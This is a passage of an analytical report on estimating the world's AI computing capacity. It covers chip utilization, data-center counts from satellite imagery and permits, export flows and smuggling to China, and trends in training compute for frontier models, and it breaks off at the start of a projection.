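For growth of 2.5x a year, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The failure rate h is one divided by the average time between failures, which is 0.34 for Titan and 0.11 for Llama 3.1. The share still working would be 73% at Titan's rate and 89% at Llama's.

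Real losses are probably much smaller, because a failure does not always destroy the chip. An operator can often restart a machine after an error, repair a connection or replace another part. If every failure took a GPU out of service for a week, the lost time would be only 0.7% at Titan's rate and 0.2% at Llama's.

Owners can also retire working chips because newer ones use scarce power and space better. Epoch AI's range of three to six years for a chip's typical life is therefore partly a judgment about economics. In Epoch's early estimate of the stock of Nvidia chips, the capacity of the Volta generation falls by about a quarter between early 2022 and mid-2023. Epoch calculated that fall from its assumed lifetimes, so it isn't evidence of how long owners keep chips in use.

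Volta's share of the total fell below half in 2021 because capacity from newer chips was growing faster. The estimate did not yet show any decline in Volta's own capacity. Epoch finds that a generation usually falls below half of the total about four years after its introduction, but this is weak evidence of how long the chips last.

### Utilization in training and inference

Even busy chips run well below their peak performance. They lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, lists this gap first among the shortcomings of the usual performance metrics.

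In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization when training its largest Llama 3.1 model, counting only the operations the model itself required. That is about 400 trillion FLOP/s per H100. The percentages are relative to peak performance at 16 bits, so they correspond to only about 20% of the 8-bit peak on which the H100e is based. Multiplying a total in H100e by 40% would therefore overestimate the work done in such a training run by a factor of two. Training at 8 bits could come closer to 40% of the 8-bit peak if it wastes no more time than training at 16 bits.

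Utilization during inference varies too much to be described by a single percentage. In SemiAnalysis's tests of the GB300 against the B300, the GB300 produced 10,008 tokens per second per GPU at one response speed and 232 at another. Each token needs roughly the same amount of arithmetic at either speed, so utilization must have fallen by a factor of about 43. For example, if the model used 40 billion parameters per token, and therefore about 80 billion operations, the GB300 would have reached 16% of its 8-bit peak at the first speed and 0.4% at the second.

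The cost per million tokens rose from $0.07 to $3.28 between the same two settings. This gives providers a strong reason to serve many users together and accept slower answers, so most inference probably runs well above the bottom of that range.

### One million H100e in a year

A rough calculation can combine these steps, starting from the 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP that one million H100e could perform in a year at full speed. The low and high values in the table are illustrative. The installed shares correspond to delays of six months and one month, and the utilization range covers both inference and training. The other values are assumptions.

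| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 63% | 93% | 1.5 |
| Powered | 90% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Functioning | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| Assigned | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Busy | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Utilization while busy, at 8 bits | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| All steps multiplied | 1.0% | 31% | 31 |
| Useful FLOP per year | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 31 |

This range is extreme because its ends require all six values to be low or all six to be high. If the steps vary independently, some of the errors cancel. Treating each range as symmetric around its middle on a logarithmic scale, and combining their widths by the square root of the sum of squares, gives about 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which still spans a factor of nine.

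Almost all of this uncertainty comes from utilization. Knowing the other five shares exactly would only reduce it from a factor of nine to eight, whereas knowing that every chip was used for training, with utilization between 20% and 40%, would reduce it to a factor of about three. Learning what the chips are running would therefore improve an estimate of work done more than refining the number of chips sold.

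### When a constant error cancels

A forecaster can reply that none of this matters for growth. If chips always deliver 6% of their peak performance, useful computation grows exactly as fast as peak performance. In general,

Growth of useful computation = growth of peak performance × growth of the share delivered

The reply is correct when the last term is 1. It is also a good approximation over long periods for the shares that can't exceed 100%. If the share of chips installed rises from 63% to 100% over five years, the increase adds only about 10% a year to growth, less than the difference between Epoch's estimates of 2.5x and 3.3x.

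Over a year or two, the same shares can matter a great deal. For example, if the stock of delivered chips grows 2.5x in a year, but the delay before chips start running lengthens from three months to six during that year, the running stock grows only 2.0x.

A change in how chips are used has a similar effect. Suppose training reaches 20% of 8-bit peak performance and inference reaches 5%. If inference rises from half of all running capacity to 80%, average utilization falls from 12.5% to 8%. If peak performance grows 2.5x over the same period, useful operations would grow only 1.6x. Those operations might still be worth more to users, since FLOP measure arithmetic and not the value of an answer.

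The reply fails most clearly when new chips suit a task better than old ones. In Epoch's model, agent capacity per unit of peak performance rose 1.8x in a year, too large a gain to leave out of any forecast of inference. But the gain came from one change of hardware, so it would be a mistake to assume it will continue. Nvidia advertises roughly three times the GB300's 4-bit performance for its next generation, Vera Rubin, while Epoch expects agent capacity per GPU to rise only 2.2x. Peak performance could therefore grow faster than the capacity to run agents in that generation.

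## Counts of installed systems and shipments across borders

A researcher can count installed machines directly instead of starting from sales. AI chips sit in large buildings that need permits, power lines and cooling equipment, and the owners often announce these buildings. Such a count can show where the hardware is and when it starts running, which company accounts can't. But it misses systems that nobody announced or noticed.

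### The supercomputer dataset

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues collected data on over 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They used automated Google searches, company announcements, the TOP500 ranking and Epoch AI's records of notable models. They included a system if it was on one campus, used chips suited to training large models and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. When they could find the number and type of chips in a system, they multiplied the number of chips by the peak speed of each to estimate its performance.

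The growth estimate comes from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running. The 16-bit performance of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. The number of chips per system and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6x a year, which together account for the 2.5x. New AI chips in general improved by only 1.38x a year in 16-bit performance. Owners of the leading systems tend to buy the best chips available, so applying the 1.6x growth in speed per chip to all chips would overstate how fast they improved.

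Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10% to 20% of existing capacity. They got this figure by comparing the dataset's total with estimates of chip production and sales, since a list of known systems can't reveal how many are unknown. Scaling the dataset up to a world total is therefore circular:

Known capacity ÷ (known capacity ÷ sales estimate) = sales estimate

If the sales estimate is 30% too high, the scaled-up total will be too. The 2.5x growth rate isn't affected by this error, but it depends on how many of the leading systems the researchers found. They found about half of the systems used in the 25 largest training runs, and few of Google's systems, because Google says little about where it installs its TPUs.

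### From a satellite image to H100e

For its data-center database, Epoch AI estimates capacity even at sites whose owners disclose little. It recognises AI data centers on satellite images by their cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Images from different dates show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
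|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction progress, and the number and size of cooling units | Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside |
| Air-quality permits | Number and capacity of backup generators | Plans change, and backup capacity can be far below peak power |
| Company statements | Power capacity, and sometimes the number of chips | Companies choose what to disclose |

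Cooling equipment indicates power because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, size and fans, and then calculates the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch says 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch first estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

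Epoch then divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and networking. This gives the number of chips, which Epoch multiplies by their speed to get the site's computing power. For most sites, Epoch doesn't know which chips are installed, so it infers the model from estimates of what the owner had bought about one quarter earlier. The figure in H100e therefore usually depends on sales data, although the IT power figure is largely independent of it.

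The choice of chip matters a great deal, as Epoch AI's five largest sites show. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
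| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own chips and has about a third less computing power per megawatt than the other four. An estimate that assumes the wrong chips could therefore be about 50% too high, even if its power figure is exact.

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers began with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI compute (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Ten months later, in September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%. The wider coverage alone would have nearly tripled the database's total, even if nobody had installed a new chip, so growth in that total overstates growth in the world's computing power.

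The 44% figure also depends on sales data, because Epoch compares its sites with the total in its sales database. For December 2026, Epoch estimates coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

### Records for the largest site

Epoch AI's record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months (ten months for power capacity), while new capacity worldwide takes about nine. The largest site can outpace the total because

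Growth of the largest site = growth of the world total × growth of the largest site's share

In 2025 the record for computing power at a single site rose 4.7x, from 100,000 to 470,000 H100 equivalents. The world's stock roughly tripled, so the largest site's share rose from about 1.5% to 2.4%. Companies were putting a larger share of their chips in one place, which they could do even if chip production stopped growing.

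Records also move in jumps, so their measured growth depends heavily on the dates chosen. The record doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e on February 17, 2025, and had reached 470,000 a year later. It grew 4.7x over that year if measured from just before the doubling, but 2.4x if measured from just after.

The record for computing power at a single site is a poor guide to the total, as a recent update shows. Epoch AI raised its figures for Colossus 2 from 946 MW and 1.11 million H100e to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. This increased the record by a third, but the combined IT power of all the sites in the database rose by only 4%, from 15.1 GW to 15.7 GW.

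The number and size of sites also depend on how a site is defined. Epoch generally groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. A stricter rule could split the largest site in two without changing the total number of chips.

### Power as a cross-check

An estimate of the number of chips in the world can be used to estimate how much electricity they need. For each chip model, Epoch AI multiplied the number sold through 2025 by the chip's maximum rated power. It then added up the results and multiplied the total by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. This gave about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

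The multiplier matches Epoch AI's finding that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centers. But Epoch's method for individual sites implies a slightly lower multiplier. It typically uses a factor of 1.74 for servers and networks and 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses, or 2.1 to 2.4 combined. With those values, the same chips would need 25 to 29 GW.

Epoch calculated the 30 GW figure from sales, so that figure can't confirm the sales data. Checking the data requires power figures from another source, such as permits, grid connections or electricity meters. Epoch's site database allows a partial check, because its power figures come largely from cooling equipment, permits and company statements. By late 2026 its 99 sites had a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. That is a rough minimum for the world's AI data centers at that date, so the sales-based figure for a year earlier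 is unlikely to be several times too high.

Dividing 20.4 GW by the 46% coverage gives about 44 GW for the whole world. This total doesn't independently support the sales-based estimate, because the coverage figure also comes from sales. The interval around the coverage figure gives a range of 26 to 68 GW.

Meter readings would be independent of the sales data, but they measure average use, which Epoch puts at 60% to 80% of a site's capacity. They also exclude chips awaiting installation. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. At the same power per H100e, those would need about 24 GW of capacity and draw 14 to 19 GW on average. A metered total of half the 30 GW needed for all 20 million would therefore be consistent with the sales data.

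Electricity data also put a rough upper limit on the number of AI chips. Chips needing 30 GW would account for nearly half of the 64 GW that SemiAnalysis estimates for all data centers, and twice as many would leave almost no power for other computing. Electricity data can therefore be used to detect an error of that size, but not to distinguish 18 million H100e from 22 million, because computing power per megawatt varies so much between sites.

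### Where the chips went

Customs records list hardware shipments between countries. In October 2026, Epoch AI combined them with data on domestic production and estimated that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

According to Epoch's figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share was 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were slower on average.

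In the supercomputer dataset, the United States has about 75% and China 15% as of March 2025, leaving 10% for all other countries. The customs estimate puts the other countries' share at 18%. The periods differ, but the dataset probably misses many systems outside the United States and China because they are too small to qualify or their owners publicise them less.

The product categories in customs data are much broader than AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data website OEC, puts global imports of processors and controllers at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's computing revenue in the fiscal year closest to 2023 was $38.9 billion, about an eighth of that. World Trade Atlas warns that such categories can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

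Adding up countries' imports can count the same chip more than once. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, may enter Mexico as a component and then enter the United States inside a server. Mexico now supplies roughly 40% of American imports of servers for AI data centers, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub*. To avoid double counting, an estimator has to subtract each country's re-exports, some of which smugglers try to hide.

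### Chips smuggled to China

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two estimates of the smuggled total, one from chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other from sales on China's gray market.

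For the first, Epoch added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing, though Epoch allows that none of them may have reached China.

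Epoch then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. This assumption largely determines the result. If all 282,000 H100e of alleged smuggling had really occurred, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million.

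Epoch estimated gray-market sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. It estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, with a usual range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. It added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports.

The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale method gives 700,000. Epoch combined them by averaging simulated results. The top of the combined range is about 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. The combined range is too narrow if the two methods share errors, and they probably do, because both rely on investigative journalism and five cases appear in both sets of evidence.

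Agreement with earlier studies is also weaker support than it appears, because Epoch took its ranges for sellers and sales in 2024 from a study by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year. The CNAS study also cites six news outlets whose reports add up to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, traced diverted chips through trade data and six months of government records, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

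### Why national totals are less certain

Smuggling hardly affects estimates of the world total, because Nvidia records the revenue wherever the chip ends up, but it makes a large difference to estimates for China. Epoch's comparisons imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. The table adds the smuggled chips.

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of 20 million H100e worldwide |
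|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 14% |

China's official figure for the end of 2025, about 1.6 million H100s if it is a 16-bit total, is near the bottom of this range. Counts of known systems don't help much. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's cluster data to compare countries, but it treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

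Market reports have a similar gap. IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC didn't specify the Nvidia models or whether the figure included smuggled chips. The Nvidia chips would equal about 100,000 H100 equivalents if they were all H20s, but 1.7 million if they were all B300s.

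Companies can rent chips abroad, so even a perfect count of the chips in their country wouldn't show how much computing power they can use. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A separate estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and inference, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

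The rented share is especially uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated it at more than a third of China's supply, but its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, uses a new model and estimates about a fifth. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts toward Malaysia's total when hardware is counted by location, and toward China's when it is counted by who can train a model on it.

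## Compute spent on training individual models

A researcher can estimate the compute used to train a model without sales data and without knowing where the chips were or who owned them. Sometimes the estimate requires no information about the chips at all.

### Two ways to estimate it

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. The first is to count operations. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, as in inference. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four, which makes six in total. For a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token,

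Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only that part counts.

The second method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Meta's Llama team published enough detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) to try both on the largest Llama 3.1 model. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

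6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating the tokens in a text to each other, which grows with the length of the text. The layer formulas in Epoch AI's *Estimation* imply that the omitted work adds at most about 8% for the 8,192-token texts in Meta's main training stage. For the 131,072-token texts in a later stage, it would more than double the work per token.

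For the hardware method, Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, each running at about 400 trillion FLOP/s. Its failure record covers 54 days of the run, or 4.7 million seconds:

16,384 × 4.0 × 10¹⁴ × 4.7 × 10⁶ = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 80% of the first result. At the same speed, the full 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days, so the gap is probably just training time that the second estimate leaves out. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because Meta's utilization figure counts only the operations that the model requires. The 400 trillion figure therefore already depends on a count of operations, and the comparison mainly tests the number of chips and the length of the run.

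An outsider using the hardware method who didn't know Meta's utilization would have to assume a figure, as in estimates of the world's useful computation. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30% to 50%, which gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same 54 days. Using the H100's 8-bit peak by mistake would double the result. Counting all 24,000 GPUs in Meta's cluster, instead of the 16,384 in the run, would increase it by almost half.

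Amodei and Hernandez (2018) compared the methods on several older models in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They usually assumed 33% utilization.

| Model | Counting operations (FLOP) | Hardware and time (FLOP) | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8 |
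| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.5 |

The methods agree to within a factor of 1.5, closer than the factor of two to three OpenAI was aiming for. But the developers of these models had described them well. For Google's translation system, OpenAI multiplied its hardware estimate by about 32, the midpoint between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, to allow for the production version's larger dataset.

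### The 2018 trend and how it ended

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that nobody could afford this for long. Compute per run was growing about tenfold a year, but its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left was therefore

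Years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ current cost)

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If the US government spent 1% of GDP on a single training run, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, the limit would be $200 billion and the trend could last five to six years. A company with a limit of $20 billion, roughly Amazon's or Google's research budget at the time, could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey presented all of these as upper bounds.

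AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* also concluded from the same data that if forecasters had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress a given increase in compute would bring.

The trend stopped almost immediately after OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for five more years. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

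Carey was right that the rate couldn't last, but it ended for reasons other than affordability in his sense. GPT-3 probably cost $5 million to $12 million to train, about the same as his figure for AlphaGo Zero and far below either of his limits.

### Which models to include

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for both the surge and the stall. From late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others. A trend line from the ordinary models of 2012 to these larger models is very steep, while a line from the first of the larger models to GPT-3 is nearly flat. Both earlier analyses had fitted a single trend to a small sample.

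Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 models and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Among unusually large models alone, it doubled about every ten months. They picked out these large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection, and they said they were not confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI updated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates. The table shows how much the answer depends on the sample.

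| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection of large runs | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Largest run only (Lyzhov) | 2018 to 2020 | Under 1.4x | Over 2 years |
| Milestone models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| Large-scale models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Notable models (Epoch AI) | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1x | 6 months |
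| Ten largest at release (Epoch AI) | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3x | 5 months |
| Ten largest at release, recent trend (Epoch AI) | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2x | 6 months |
| Notable language models (Epoch AI) | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5x | 4 months |

The last rate is the most misleading one to extend, because language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, the ten largest language models grew by about 5x a year. Over five years, growth of 9.5x a year gives a projection 67 times as large as growth of 4.1x a year, though both rates come from the same database.

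The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Epoch's figure of 4.2x since 2018 leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, on the grounds that most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3x.

Epoch recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of growth in training compute, and tested it by starting from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At those rates, the largest training run would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

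This is less impressive than it looks, because nobody had those rates in 2020. With data from before GPT-3, Epoch gets growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the largest ones. A forecaster using those rates could have predicted anything from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. That range contains Epoch's estimate, but its top is almost nine times its bottom, even though the forecast covers less than three years.

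### The current rate and where it comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x a year. After five years, growth at the top of that range would lead to 7.6 times as much training compute as growth at the bottom.

The compute used in the largest known training run has grown slightly more slowly than 5x a year. The largest is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, or growth of 4.3x a year between the two models.

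To find out what drives the growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs. It used the ten largest models at any time since 2018, a longer period than the 5x figure covers.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
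| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly for these models. Different details are missing for different models, so each trend comes from a slightly different sample. Utilization may also have contributed to the gap. It rose about 1.1x a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch left it out because that was too few models.

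Together, more chips and faster chips increase training compute 2.4x a year, nearly the same as the 2.5x annual growth Epoch AI finds in new computing capacity worldwide. On these figures, training compute has outgrown the hardware supply mostly because developers have made their training runs longer.

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers runs of much more than a year unlikely under current conditions. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, the 5x trend would fall to about 3.3x. Developers could make up the difference by building larger clusters or spreading a run over several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

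### Models without published details

All of these trends rely on estimates for individual models, and developers of the leading models rarely publish the inputs. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks them to do so routinely. Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three 90% ranges: a factor of 3 in either direction if the developer has published the main details, a factor of 10 if Epoch had to make an ambiguous assumption, and a factor of 31 if it had to guess most of the inputs.

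GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch estimated its hardware and training time from secondhand reports. The range for its training compute is about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the upper end exceeds the central estimate for Grok 4. Errors this large partly cancel in a trend fitted to many models if they go in both directions, but not in a claim about the largest training run, which depends on one model.

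When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models with known training compute, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and uses the curves to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores. The method assumes that the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the others. Epoch warns against using such estimates to study how performance depends on compute, since that would be circular.

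The assumption fails for recent models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new techniques for training models to reason let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though Epoch calls this figure rough. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. If the comparison models didn't use these techniques, an estimate based on test scores could therefore be about ten times too high.

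### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

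Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI found a cheaper way to make a better model. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. New reasoning techniques made extra post-training unusually valuable, but they required many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it applied the techniques to a smaller model. GPT-4.5 may also have disappointed the company. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

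This is an inference, because Epoch AI can't see OpenAI's records, but the broader pattern supports it. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, by Epoch's estimates. Growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times as much. The largest runs did keep growing, but they didn't always produce the best models. A forecaster tracking the best models would therefore have measured growth of less than 1.6x a year, while one tracking the largest runs would have measured about 5x.

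Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but Epoch's summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary is somewhat behind Epoch's other data, since it also lists New Carlisle as the largest data center. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026.

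### What counts as training

Even a developer with complete records would have to decide what to include in a model's training compute. Epoch's database counts the compute used for the final run and for training any pre-trained model the developer started from, but leaves out failed attempts and experiments. It records fine-tuning (further training on a finished model) in a separate column.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate. In this kind of post-training, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, but it is also part of training. The formula of six operations per parameter and token doesn't cover it, because the model may generate many tokens that it never learns from. Anyone estimating this compute would need to know how many attempts the developer generated, how long they were and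 how many were discarded.

The hardware method also has trouble, because chips usually run at lower utilization when generating text than in pre-training. At the earlier illustrative values of 20% of 8-bit peak for training and 5% for inference, a developer that split its chip time equally between pre-training and generating attempts would spend a fifth of its FLOP on generation, but probably half of its money.

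These gaps mattered little while post-training was about 1% of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and Epoch thinks such growth can't last much more than a year. The same question came up in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to play games against itself. Epoch could set AlphaGo Zero aside as an unusual case, but it can't do that with the leading language models.

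Training data written by other models is another problem. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its data. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. By the formula, pre-training the smallest of these, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, took 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding the large model's training compute would multiply that by more than 50. A researcher who then added up all the Llama models would count the large model's training several times.

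### The largest run as a share of the world's compute

xAI released Grok 4 in mid-2025, so comparing it with the world's hardware requires an estimate of the stock at that time. A smooth curve between Epoch's totals of about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later gives about 12 million. If chips take three months to come online, about 9 million of those would have been running. Epoch AI's older estimate of Nvidia's stock, 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, gives a similar result. Extending it by six months at 2.3x a year gives about 6 million H100e, or 10 million for all makers if Nvidia had 60% of the total.

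The share depends on what the chips could have done in a year.

| World total used for comparison | FLOP in a year | Grok 4's share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million H100e at 8-bit peak | 7.5 × 10²⁹ | 0.07% |
| 12 million H100e at 16-bit peak | 3.7 × 10²⁹ | 0.13% |
| 12 million H100e at 40% of 16-bit peak | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 0.33% |
| 9 million H100e at 40% of 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 0.45% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the estimate for Grok 4 counts operations that chips actually performed. The largest known training run therefore took roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of the computation that the world's AI chips could have done that year if they had all been training models.

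If the run lasted three months at 40% utilization, it would have needed about 160,000 H100s, or 1.3% of the stock. That is plausible, since the largest known site had about 200,000 H100 equivalents at the time.

If training compute grows faster than the stock, the share rises every year:

Growth of the share = growth of training compute ÷ growth of the stock

If the compute used by the largest training run grows 5x a year and total computation grows 2.5x, the run's share of the total doubles each year. The table starts from a share of 0.33% in mid-2025 and shows when the largest run would use 10% and 100% of a year's computation. The 10% is an illustrative limit on what a single developer could devote to one run.

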